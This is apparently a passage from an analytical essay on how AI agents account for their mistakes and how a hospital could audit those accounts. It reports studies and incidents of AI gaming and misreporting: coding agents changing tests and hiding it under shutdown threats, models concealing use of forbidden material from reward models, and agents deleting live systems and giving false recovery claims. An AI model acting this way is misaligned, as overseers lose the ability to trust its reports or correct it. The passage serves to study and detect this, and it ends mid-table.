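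An account is unreasonable if it doesn't fit what "everyone knows". A millionaire who is depressed about being a failure will puzzle people, because everyone knows that millionaires are not failures. A machine's account can be unreasonable even when the same words would be fine from a person. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, repeated an experiment in which a human or a robot offers someone a cookie and two dollars. Earlier studies had found that people imagine "phantom costs", such as bad intentions, behind an offer that is too generous and poorly explained. The explanation in this experiment was that the human or robot had already eaten cookies with friends. That is plausible from a person, but robots don't eat, and the explanation reduced trust in the robot and acceptance of its offer. An AI agent that explains its conduct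 by saying it panicked risks a similar loss of trust.

If the approver finds the hospital's account unreasonable, more background may help. But if the approver thinks the harm was too great for any excuse, the hospital should stop rewriting the account and offer a remedy.

People may also stay silent without having accepted an account. Scott and Lyman describe situations in which people let odd conduct pass because they would lose something by challenging it. Guests at a party overlook a lie to keep the evening pleasant. Teenagers don't question a friend's sexual boasts because objecting could cut off information they can't easily get elsewhere. A ward manager who needs the purchasing agent to order tomorrow's gloves has a similar reason to stay silent, so a hospital that only counted complaints would overestimate acceptance.

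### When denial works and when it backfires

The classic experiment on honouring accounts dealt with minor offences. According to Felson and Ribner, Blumstein and colleagues found in 1974 that the type of account predicted people's judgments of an offender better than the nature of the offence did. People were also more likely to honour an account if they thought the offender was penitent. In a 1978 study by Dedrick, a boy who had behaved arrogantly received milder sanctions if he accounted for his behaviour afterwards.

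Felson and Ribner wanted to know whether this held for violent crime. They took the imprisoned men whose statements they had sorted and expressed each man's prison sentence as a share of the legal maximum for his offence.

| What the man said | Share of the heaviest maximum term | Share of the heaviest minimum term |
|---|---|---|
| Denied guilt | 65% | 73% |
| Claimed self-defence | 51% | 56% |
| Gave another justification | 48% | 45% |
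| Gave an excuse | 47% | 39% |
| Admitted guilt without explanation | 40% | 31% |

The more blame a man accepted, the lighter his sentence tended to be, but the effect was small. Accounts explained 8 per cent of the variation in maximum terms and 5 per cent in minimum terms. Once Felson and Ribner allowed for the type of crime, earlier arrests and the number of blows, those figures fell to 5.3 and 2.7 per cent, and the effect on minimum terms was no longer statistically significant. Officials recorded the accounts after sentencing, so Felson and Ribner had to assume that each man had told the court the same thing. A long sentence might itself make a man more inclined to protest his innocence.

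Riordan, Marlin and Gidwani (1988) found nearly the opposite for denials in *Accounts Offered For Unethical Research Practices*, a mail survey of a random sample of psychologists. Each psychologist read about a fictitious researcher who had plagiarised a paper or fabricated data, then read the researcher's excuse, justification or denial. They judged both the act and the researcher's character most favourably after a denial and least favourably after a justification.

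Denial most likely did so well in one study and so badly in the other because a court had already convicted every man in the prison study. A denial could no longer create doubt about his guilt, and only suggested that he was not sorry. The psychologists had a short description and no verdict, so a denial could still create doubt. Severity cannot explain the difference, because both studies concern serious wrongdoing. Felson and Ribner acknowledge that denying guilt may lower the chance of a conviction, and the men for whom it worked would never have entered their sample. I would not consider the question settled, because a prison term and a questionnaire rating are very different outcomes.

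Severity helps explain why excuses and justifications work better after minor offences. Someone whose colleague arrives ten minutes late mostly wants to get on with the day, and a decent excuse makes that possible. After a killing, people look for remorse, and an explanation can get in the way of it. Justifications also require the audience to share the value they appeal to. Few psychologists, for example, can think of circumstances in which fabricating data is right, but voters may well share a politician's priorities. McGraw found that justifications repaired politicians' reputations better than excuses, although neither reduced blame.

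If an AI agent keeps a good record of its actions, the hospital can check a denial within minutes, so the agent is in a position closer to that of the convicted men than to that of the researcher in the questionnaire. If a designer tests accounts on people who see no record, denial may appear to work very well. The designer should ask people to judge the account twice, before and after they see the evidence.

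### A robot taxi runs a stop sign

For *The Role of Accounts and Apologies in Mitigating Blame*, Stowers (2017) had 507 American adults read a story about Charles, who takes a taxi to the airport to fly to a job interview. The driver, either a man called John or an autonomous robot, runs a stop sign and causes a crash. Charles is hurt and misses his flight.

In some versions of the story, the driver explains that it didn't intend an accident and thought there was enough time to pull out. In others, participants read that the driver gave no explanation, or read nothing about an explanation. Stowers varied the apology in the same three ways. Participants rated blame and trustworthiness on scales from 1 to 7.

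| Average rating | Given | Story states that it was not given | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, by explanation | 5.40 | 5.53 | 5.62 |
| Blame, by apology | 5.42 | 5.70 | 5.43 |
| Trustworthiness, by explanation | 3.03 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Apologising barely helped the driver compared with a story that didn't mention an apology, but people blamed the driver more when the story said the driver had not apologised. A study that compared only "apologised" with "did not apologise" would have made apologising look helpful, when the difference came mostly from the added blame for not apologising.

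Stowers measured the size of these effects with partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}}+SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here *SS* stands for a sum of squares, a measure of variation. The top line is the variation associated with the explanation or the apology, and the bottom line adds the variation that nothing in the study accounts for. For blame, the result was 0.02 for explanations and 0.02 for apologies. For trustworthiness, it was 0.04 for explanations. Blame varied so little across the three explanation conditions that no two of them differed significantly.

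People blamed the robot and John about equally, which suggests that at least some of the research on human accounts applies to machines. But participants were never told whether the driver really had thought there was enough time, so those who accepted the excuse could not check it.

### Errors, choices and compensation

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) comes closer to comparing an excuse with a justification. A human or robot partner led participants into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The error explanation repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the choice explanation repaired only trust in its ability. Again, it made no difference whether the partner was human.

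This seems to conflict with Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips's report that a robot's justifications reduced moral criticism of it while mere explanations did not, but the two may be compatible. Somebody who has just walked into a hazard has little reason to agree that speed mattered more than their safety. If the partner had taken the risk to reach a casualty, the same person might have thought the choice was right. On this reading, a justification works when the listener would have ranked the two values the same way, and a designer can ask listeners directly how they would rank them.

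In *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, a robot did something morally ambiguous and explained it as good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. These explanations had little effect on moral judgments or trust. One exception was that people in the same room as the robot held it less responsible for restricting someone's freedom if it called this behaviour normal. People whose own way of explaining the behaviour differed from the robot's also preferred to stand further away from it, although their trust ratings did not differ significantly. I think this is a reason to measure what people do as well as what they report.

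Offering something useful may matter more than the choice of words. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance failures, and found that compensation worked best.

No single repair strategy works best in every situation. In *I don't believe you* (2019), the best way for a robot to repair trust depended on how the experimenters framed its offence. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, describe the results for apologies, denials and promises as mixed, and suspect that people's beliefs about the robot's mind are one reason. For example, an apology may mean more to someone who thinks the robot can feel regret. They recruited 400 people to test the idea.

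### Which apology people want from a chatbot

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. The chatbot either suggested nursing or teaching after Alice said she liked solving problems, invented a research paper, or got the time of a booking wrong. Participants chose one apology from each pair they were shown. The rote version was just "I'm sorry", the explanatory version added a cause, and the empathic version focused on the harm to Alice.

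The researchers turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each apology a score *β*, such that the probability that people prefer apology *i* to apology *j* is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

People preferred explanatory apologies overall and rote ones least, but this varied with the mistake. When the AI got a booking time wrong, people clearly preferred the explanation. When it gave sexist career advice, they preferred empathy, and the explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". When it invented a paper, no apology beat another by a statistically significant margin.

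In the career advice scenario, the chatbot explained that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, and some participants heard this as blaming the data. Across all three scenarios, 12 per cent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or shifted blame, and 19 per cent found its information unnecessary. Ordinary users therefore seem to share the suspicion that blaming training is a weak excuse.

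However, they were not especially strict about causal explanations. The chatbot explained the invented paper by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That is equally true when it cites a paper correctly, yet the apology with this explanation still ranked nominally highest.

The study is good evidence about the wording of apologies but poor evidence about whether people accept them. People had to pick one of two apologies, so they may not have been satisfied with the one they chose. In every conversation, the chatbot then corrected its mistake and Alice thanked it, whereas an approver whose money has gone to the wrong supplier would be more upset.

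### Reasons with nothing in them

In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues studied how people respond to reasons that have the form of an explanation but no content. The textbook example is a person who asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), they concluded that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is smaller, and think about the content only if something prompts them to. People notice when an explanation is missing, but an empty, or "placebic", one may satisfy them.

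This casts some doubt on how to interpret Blumstein's result. If the type of account matters more than the offence when the offence is minor, that may be partly because people respond to an account's form without examining its content. A busy ward manager might readily accept "The agent paid the invoice because it was processing invoices." A study of accounts should therefore include a placebic one as a control. If people accept a real excuse no more readily than an empty one, the excuse's content isn't contributing to its acceptance.

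More information can also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from agents that work from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People trusted the system less with full explanations than with no explanation, although the system deserved their trust. Contrastive explanations, which explain why the agent did one thing instead of another, produced more trust than full ones, but people did not consistently prefer them. The researchers speculate that the full explanations were too long or complex. A hospital that maximised trust ratings might therefore shorten the account its auditor needs.

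Two further experiments compared good explanations with bad ones, and their results differed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time, each with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. None of the explanations raised the trust people reported, and for the best classifier they lowered it. Nobody was fooled into trusting the worst classifier, whatever explanation came with it. With the 76 per cent classifier, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were unfaithful. So people can, to some extent, tell good explanations from bad when they can see the system succeed and fail.

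Without that help, they may do worse than chance. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the result stated in its title, and also that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. The paper covers claims in general rather than an agent's own conduct, but its findings may extend to false excuses, since these are also claims.

### Watching what follows an apology

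*From Apology to Action* (2026) examines behaviour rather than ratings. In the study, two copies of the same language model play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. After certain outcomes, each player decides whether to apologise. The study then examines whether a player that apologised goes on to cooperate, and how its opponent responds.

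One could summarise the first of these as a difference between two rates:

$$R=P(\text{cooperates next}\mid\text{apologised})-P(\text{cooperates next}\mid\text{did not apologise})$$

If *R* is near zero, the apology does not help predict the agent's next move. A hospital could calculate something similar by comparing how often an agent repeats a breach after an account that promised a change with how often it does so after one that didn't. This requires enough breaches to count, which a hospital ideally won't have, so the vendor is better placed to do it in a test system. The opponent's response is less useful here, because an agent's forgiveness of a copy of itself is weak evidence of what an approver would do.

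### What acceptance is evidence of

Acceptance shows that an account fits its audience, meaning that people understood it, thought the motive suitable, and did not think the harm was too serious for such an account. This is useful to know because even a true account leaves the dispute open if everyone rejects it. The hospital may be able to make the account more acceptable by using plainer language or offering a better remedy.

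Acceptance is poor evidence that an account is true, because most of these experiments gave people no way to find out what was true. It is also poor evidence of fairness. Scott and Lyman include prostitutes and members of ethnic minorities among the people whom audiences tend to regard as deserving harm. Suppose an agent wrongly cut off payments to such a group and its operator justified this as a precaution against fraud. A panel drawn from the general public might readily accept that justification even though the people who lost their payments would not.

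The makeup of the panel affects the results even in less charged cases. In Stowers's study, women blamed the driver more than men did (5.61 against 5.42) and trusted it less (2.62 against 2.97). Friends and relatives also accept excuses that strangers would refuse. Researchers should therefore report acceptance separately for the people an act harmed and for bystanders, so that a large number of satisfied bystanders does not outweigh those harmed.

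### A study that separates true accounts from false ones

A designer can add the missing factor, whether each account is true, by keeping its wording fixed and changing the facts behind it. The hospital's payment could serve as the example, in a version where the hospital allows an exception to the approval rule when a ward is about to run out of supplies.

| Account | Wording | Record that makes it true | Record that makes it false |
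|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | "The agent could not have known that the approval was old." | The status displayed no date | The status displayed its date |
| Justification | "The agent paid because the ward was about to run out." | It checked the stock before paying, and held the invoice in reruns with plenty of stock | It checked the stock only after paying |
| Admission | "The agent overlooked a date that showed the approval was old." | The status displayed Monday's date | The status wrongly displayed Thursday's date |
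| Denial | "The agent did not make this payment." | An employee submitted it | The agent submitted it |

A false admission may look harmless, but this one would protect the team whose approval system displayed the wrong date.

The study randomly assigns 1,600 people who approve payments at work to the eight combinations, 200 to each. Everyone reads one account and can open the record. They are asked whether they believe the account and, separately, whether it settles the matter for them. The questions have to be separate because a person can believe a justification and still think the reason wasn't good enough. The researchers also log who opens the record and who would let the agent make its next large payment without supervision.

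The main result is discrimination, the acceptance of true accounts minus the acceptance of false ones:

$$D=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false})$$

A score of 1 would mean that people accepted every true account and no false one. At 0 they accept both equally often, and below 0 they prefer the false ones. With invented figures, counting an account as accepted when the reader regards the matter as settled, the results might be:

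| Account | True, accepted | False, accepted | Average | *D*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 84% | 76% | 80% | 8 ± 8 |
| Excuse | 78% | 62% | 70% | 16 ± 9 |
| Justification | 60% | 34% | 47% | 26 ± 9 |
| Denial | 70% | 22% | 46% | 48 ± 9 |

Readers in this example rarely notice false admissions, perhaps because few people check whether somebody is taking too much blame. They catch false denials most often, since they can easily see from the record who submitted the payment. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this difference and choose admissions for everything.

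A smaller group should read the accounts without the record. The true and false versions are worded identically, so this group has no way to tell them apart, and a discrimination score well away from zero would point to a fault in the study. Another group should get the placebic account, and a third should get no account.

The same figures show how little a reader's acceptance reveals about a single case. If a share *π* of the excuses an agent gives are true, the probability that an accepted one is true is

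$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{\pi\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})}{\pi\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true})+(1-\pi)\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false})}$$

If 80 per cent of excuses are true, an accepted excuse has an 83 per cent chance of being true, only three percentage points higher than for excuses overall.

Suppose a copywriter then makes the excuse warmer, and acceptance rises to 88 per cent for the true version and 82 per cent for the false one. Average acceptance rises from 70 to 85 per cent, which would look like a success on a satisfaction survey, but discrimination between the true and false versions falls from 16 percentage points to 6.

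The hospital could get a better result by printing a picture of the status the agent saw directly under the excuse. Readers would then see the date, if there was one, without opening anything. If that cut acceptance of the false excuse from 62 to 30 per cent and left the true one at 78, discrimination, the gap between the two, would triple to 48 points, even though average acceptance would fall to 54 per cent.

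## How accounts are gamed, and how to detect it

If a hospital judges accounts by how many people accept them, whoever writes the accounts will eventually get better at winning acceptance. The easiest way to do that may be to distort the truth slightly or to avoid giving an account at all. This is gaming, and it can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a vendor that trains its purchasing agent on customers' ratings may end up with an agent that games its accounts.

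### Ways of not giving an account

Scott and Lyman describe three strategies for avoiding an account: mystification, referral and switching identity.

The simplest way to mystify, or hint at reasons one cannot give, is to say "It's a long story". People are more likely to honour this when there is no time for a full account, as when students meet somebody on the way to class. A more elaborate version hints at secret facts, as Sherlock Holmes does with Dr Watson. An AI agent mystifies when it writes that its decision "emerged from complex patterns in a neural network", which is true of everything it does. Unlike the students, it can't plead lack of time. Companies tend to cite trade secrets or security. These can be good reasons to withhold an explanation from the public, but seldom from an auditor who has a duty of confidence.

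Scott and Lyman associate referral with sick people, who refer questions to their doctors, and with subordinates, who refer them to their superiors. An agent that writes "please contact your administrator" is often right to do so, because it did not decide to deploy itself. Referral between organizations is worse because it can be circular. For example, a hospital sends a supplier to the agent's vendor, and the vendor replies that the hospital configured the agent. The supplier can detect this by recording each referral and checking whether a name repeats. The hospital can prevent it by keeping the duty to answer until another party accepts that duty in writing.

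Scott and Lyman illustrate identity switching with a Mexican worker who comes home after a night of infidelity. His wife asks where he has been, and he answers that it is none of a wife's business. She asks what kind of father he is. He replies that he is a man and she is a woman. Each of them invokes roles that support their own view of whether the question is proper. An AI agent switches identity in the same way if it has paid invoices for months as "your purchasing agent" and then, when someone questions a payment, writes that it is only a language model and cannot make decisions.

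Air Canada tried a corporate version of identity switching after its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, incorrect information about bereavement fares and the airline refused to honour it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) recount in *The accountability vacuum* that Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars. Scott and Lyman note that switching identity casts doubt on the speaker's commitment to the earlier identity. A hospital should therefore keep any brochure in which a vendor described its agent as a reliable colleague, so that it can show the change if the vendor later describes the agent differently.

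### Stock excuses and free admissions

"An unexpected interaction between systems" could explain the 12,000-euro payment, a deleted folder or an hour without email. A stock excuse like this may be true, but nobody can learn from it what to repair.

The hospital can test for stock excuses with a matching exercise. It takes ten of the agent's accounts, removes the names, dates and amounts, and asks an employee to match them to the ten incidents in the record. Someone who guesses will get one right on average, and four or more about 2 per cent of the time. If a careful reader does no better than guessing, the accounts contain almost nothing specific to the events. A good score is less informative, since an account can be both specific and false.

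Admissions can be just as empty. An agent risks nothing by admitting carelessness, whereas an employee would risk a reprimand. A company that "takes full responsibility" gives up little if its contract excludes liability. Such an admission can also end an inquiry before anyone asks who gave the agent its permissions. An admission is suspect if it comes without a remedy, meaning that nobody pays and nothing changes by a stated date.

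An agent can also be wrong about the remedy. After Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025, its user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether the data was recoverable. The agent replied that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Medsker and Virmani call the reply a lie. It may have been a mistake, but either way Lemkin could check it by trying the rollback.

### Blaming the machine

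Medsker and Virmani trace much of the trouble to the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant call a person autonomous if they can act on principles they have reflected on and endorsed. When an incident report blames "autonomous behaviour", the evidence supports only the engineers' meaning, but the explanation is persuasive because it suggests the philosophers' one. The report therefore seems to explain the failure without identifying anyone responsible. Medsker and Virmani want such reports to specify the human decisions that gave the system its permissions.

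California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not claim that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented the law as a guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others, so a vendor could still argue that a hospital's instructions caused a bad payment. That seems right, because the vendor would be blaming a specific party and a court could test the claim. The law applies only to defences in civil cases, so a company can still blame its AI in a press release.

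A company can also blame one employee. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their cloud spending. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani object that the agent acted too fast for any human to intervene, and that Amazon had never extended its two-person approval rule to agents. They borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the engineer's position, who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

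The broad permissions probably did contribute, so Amazon's account looks incomplete rather than false. A list of everyone who made a relevant decision would have shown what it left out.

### Training on approval

AI companies often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model normally receives only the text of an answer, so it can't check how the model arrived at it. A model that breaks a rule may lose points if its answer reports the breach, but it appears to have obeyed if the answer leaves the breach out.

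Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured this effect with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. When a reward model picked the best of up to 16 responses, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the book fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent.

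Some of that improvement didn't come from using the forbidden solution, because accuracy also rose when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one. But the model was still 15 percentage points more accurate with the right solution than with the unrelated one, so it used the forbidden solution far more often than it reported.

In the second task, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. Picking the highest-scoring response made it rely on them more. Naming the profession then raised the rate of stereotypical answers by 20.9 points, compared with 7.6 points without this selection. Acknowledgements rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

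Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also showing the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden material. This applies the logic of the hospital's reruns during training. Their models are old and small, so we can learn little about current agents from their percentages, but the incentive exists wherever a judge sees only the account. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model rewarded for plausible reasoning learns to produce it whether or not it matches what the model computed. Scoring each step separately does not fully solve this, because a step can look sound and have no connection to the answer.

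A persuasive account can also mislead the judge. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model to behave in ways that conflicted with rules it was given later. The model increasingly broke those rules and generated plausible justifications for doing so. A small judge model sometimes identified a violation when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. With a more capable judge, this happened in at most 2 of 60 cases.

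Whoever judges the hospital's accounts can guard against this by comparing the payment with the rule and writing down a verdict before reading the account. If the account changes their verdict, they should be able to point to the fact in the record that changed it.

### Fairwashing

Researchers studied misleading explanations well before AI agents could write their own. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave the name to promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They imagined a company that has an unfair model and shows an auditor a simpler, fairer-looking one as its explanation. They measured unfairness as

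$$|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)|$$

where *ŷ* = 1 is a favourable prediction and *s* is the group a person belongs to. In one test, a model predicted from 1994 US census data who earned more than 50,000 dollars. Its unfairness between men and women was 0.13. The researchers found an explanation that agreed with 90.8 per cent of its predictions and had an unfairness of only 0.058. An auditor who checked only the level of agreement might have accepted it, although it concealed more than half of the gap.

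Testing an explanation on people it was not designed for may not reveal that it makes an unfair model look fair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations agreed with the model about as well for a new group of people as for the original one, and even carried over to other models. On three of four datasets, explanations less than half as unfair as the model still matched more than 90 per cent of its decisions.

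Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the first detection method in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). It measures how well an explanation matches the model for each group separately. Errors in a fairwashed explanation differ between groups, because making the groups look equal requires correcting in opposite directions, whereas errors in an honest explanation are similar across groups. The method worked even against an opponent who knew about it. The researchers also proved that an imperfect explanation of an unfair model understates the unfairness even if its errors are the same for every group. An auditor therefore cannot infer intent to deceive just because an explanation looks fairer than the model.

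Later results are mixed. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a quality measure that, in its tests, always scored correct explanations higher than manipulated ones. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes proofs that detection is computationally hard in general. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, show that larger audits reduce the room for manipulation without eliminating it.

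Cherry-picking is closer to what an agent might do with an account, because every explanation the agent offers can be true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application is rejected. The lender tells her that she would have been approved if she earned 10,000 euros more and had worked two more years. This is true, but it is also true that the lender would have approved her if she were a man.

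In one test by Hinns and colleagues, an auditor who checked ten cases found no cherry-picking, while a check of 100 found it in eight. If cherry-picking shows in 8 per cent of cases, a random sample of ten has a 43 per cent chance (0.92¹⁰) of missing it. The auditor would need 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Random variation between explanations also often hid the selection, so they recommend fixing the procedure in advance rather than trying to catch offenders afterwards. For a hospital, that means using a template and letting nobody drop lines from it after seeing the facts.

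### Coding agents that cheated

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used theories from criminology to study what AI agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An honest agent would leave the faulty test failing and report it. An agent cheated if it changed the tests or broke the specification to pass.

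Each model attempted every task six times: twice under no pressure, twice after criticism for repeated failure, and twice under a threat of shutdown. One attempt in each pair included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. The researchers preregistered their plan for five models and added two more models later.

The two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in their 240 episodes and told the user about the faulty test in 238. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600. Two AI judges read the reasoning and final report from each cheating episode. In 454 of the 467 (97 per cent), both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning, so it could not honestly have claimed ignorance. In 161, the agent had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The table shows what the agents told the user.

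| Model | Episodes with cheating, of 120 | Explained the conflict clearly | Presented the code as following the specification | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 15 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 12 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 64 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 467 | 142 | 101 | 159 |

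Another 117 reports disclosed the problem only in part. Some used phrases such as "calibration expectation", which refer to the odd behaviour without making clear that it breaks the specification. Many reports also stated, correctly, that all tests passed, but left out how. The researchers had planned to find disclosures with a keyword search, but it found only 95 reports, while the judges found 259 that disclosed at least part of the conflict. A hospital that scanned its agent's accounts for words like "error" could undercount disclosures just as badly.

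Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen but usually explained what it had done. It would be much easier to supervise than Gemini. But if a clear explanation were enough to excuse the breach, an agent could break any rule as long as it explained itself clearly.

The auditor note's effects varied by model. Across the five registered models, it did not reduce cheating by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6 cheated in 75 per cent of episodes with the note and 97 per cent without it, and Kimi cheated in 26 of 60 episodes with it and 57 of 60 without it. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often either way, but the share of their cheating episodes in which their reasoning mentioned possible detection was higher with the note. It rose from 18 to 53 per cent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 per cent for Qwen.

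In one of these episodes, Qwen changed a faulty test and reasoned that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". It had addressed this justification to an auditor before anyone asked for one, although investigators usually have good reason to trust an early explanation more than one that appears after a complaint. Ozer and Nti quote such episodes without counting them, so it is unclear how common they are.

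The researchers later added a short instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Much of the cheating therefore came from an unclear instruction, so whoever wrote it is partly at fault. The unclear instruction doesn't excuse the agents' silence, because they could have reported the conflict without being told to.

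Asking the models beforehand would not have revealed that they would cheat. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 tasks. Some other models did choose shortcuts when told to imagine human impulses such as stress. Those answers contained an average of 3.23 techniques of neutralization, the justifications that Sykes and Matza described in young offenders, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. Several justifications packed into one account may therefore be a useful warning sign, although nobody has tested this on real accounts.

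The analysis of what agents disclosed was exploratory. One of the two judges was GPT-5.6 itself, the tasks were much smaller than real work, and the agents could not alter the log. Ozer and Nti note that investigators of a real security incident in July 2026 found faked tool calls in about 7 per cent of transcripts. The tests below therefore assume a record that the agent cannot write to.

### Counting the accidents

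People honour the plea of accident because accidents are rare, so a hospital can check the plea by counting. Assume that independent audits have found stale data to be the cause of 10 per cent of payment incidents. The agent has since been involved in 60 incidents and has pleaded stale data in 14 of them. If the pleas were true and the rate had not changed, the hospital would expect six. The probability of 14 or more is

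$$P(X\ge 14)=\sum_{k=14}^{60}\binom{60}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{60-k}\approx 0.002$$

or about one in 500.

This is good evidence that something is wrong, but it does not prove that the agent gave false excuses. The approval system may have become slower, so that stale data really is more common. A single fault may have caused several of the incidents, in which case they are not independent and the formula overstates the evidence. The 10 per cent rate is also an estimate, and if the true rate is 15 per cent, the probability of 14 or more pleas rises to about 6 per cent. A hospital that ran the test on 20 honest agents would also have a 4 per cent chance of getting at least one result this extreme.

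The count also doesn't show which pleas are false. The hospital has to check all 14 against the record to see whether the data was stale and whether its date was displayed. An agent that pleaded stale data in only six of 60 incidents would pass the test, even if all six pleas were false.

### What a false excuse should cost

Audits can also make false excuses less attractive in the first place. Take a payment for which there is no true excuse, so that the account-giver must either admit the fault or invent something. An admission costs 4, in whatever unit matters to the account-giver. A false excuse costs 1 if nobody exposes it, since somebody still has to answer questions about it, and 20 if an audit exposes it. If the hospital audits a share *q* of all excuses, a false one costs on average

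$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\cdot 20=1+19q$$

This is more than 4 once *q* exceeds 3/19, or about 16 per cent. For 60 excuses, that means ten audits.

The calculation assumes that an audit always exposes a false excuse, and that the account-giver knows the rate but cannot predict which excuses the hospital will audit. It also assumes that the account-giver cares only about the average cost, and is the one who pays it. The result changes quickly with the figures:

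| What changes | Admission is cheaper once *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| Audits expose only half of the false excuses | 32% |
| An exposed false excuse costs 40 | 8% |
| An admission costs 2 | 5% |
| An admission costs 10 | 47% |

A hospital that punishes admissions of fault harshly therefore needs many more audits. If its audits expose fewer than 16 per cent of false excuses, even auditing every excuse will not be enough to deter them. If auditors examined every excuse and wrongly rejected more than 16 per cent of the true ones, an account-giver with a true excuse would do better to confess to something it had not done.

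These penalties make sense for a vendor or a head of department, but an agent loses nothing when somebody exposes its excuse. For an agent, the penalty has to be a lower training score that makes similar answers less likely in future. The agent then doesn't need to know *q* or weigh anything up. The penalty's effect depends on how often audits exposed false excuses during training, and a developer who stops auditing after release may not notice if the agent's behaviour changes.

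The size of the penalty may also stop mattering, because some training methods use only the ranking of two answers. An admission then ranks above a false excuse if an audit exposes the excuse, and below it if not, whether the penalty is 20 or 2,000. Audits would then have to expose more than half of all false excuses, instead of 16 per cent, for training to favour admissions.

The signal penalises only the excuses that auditors catch. Over time, the remaining false excuses will tend to be the ones they miss, so audits may expose a smaller share and the hospital or vendor will have to improve them. Announcing audits would make this worse, since an agent could learn to be honest only when it expects one. Rewarding honesty separately from the task, as in OpenAI's confession training, helps by reducing the reward an agent loses when it admits a fault. If it loses no more by admitting the fault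 than by making an excuse that goes unexposed, even a few audits are enough to favour admission.

### A checklist

Every countermeasure has a cost of its own, so a hospital should start with the forms of gaming it has actually seen.

| Form of gaming | Sign | Countermeasure | What the countermeasure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
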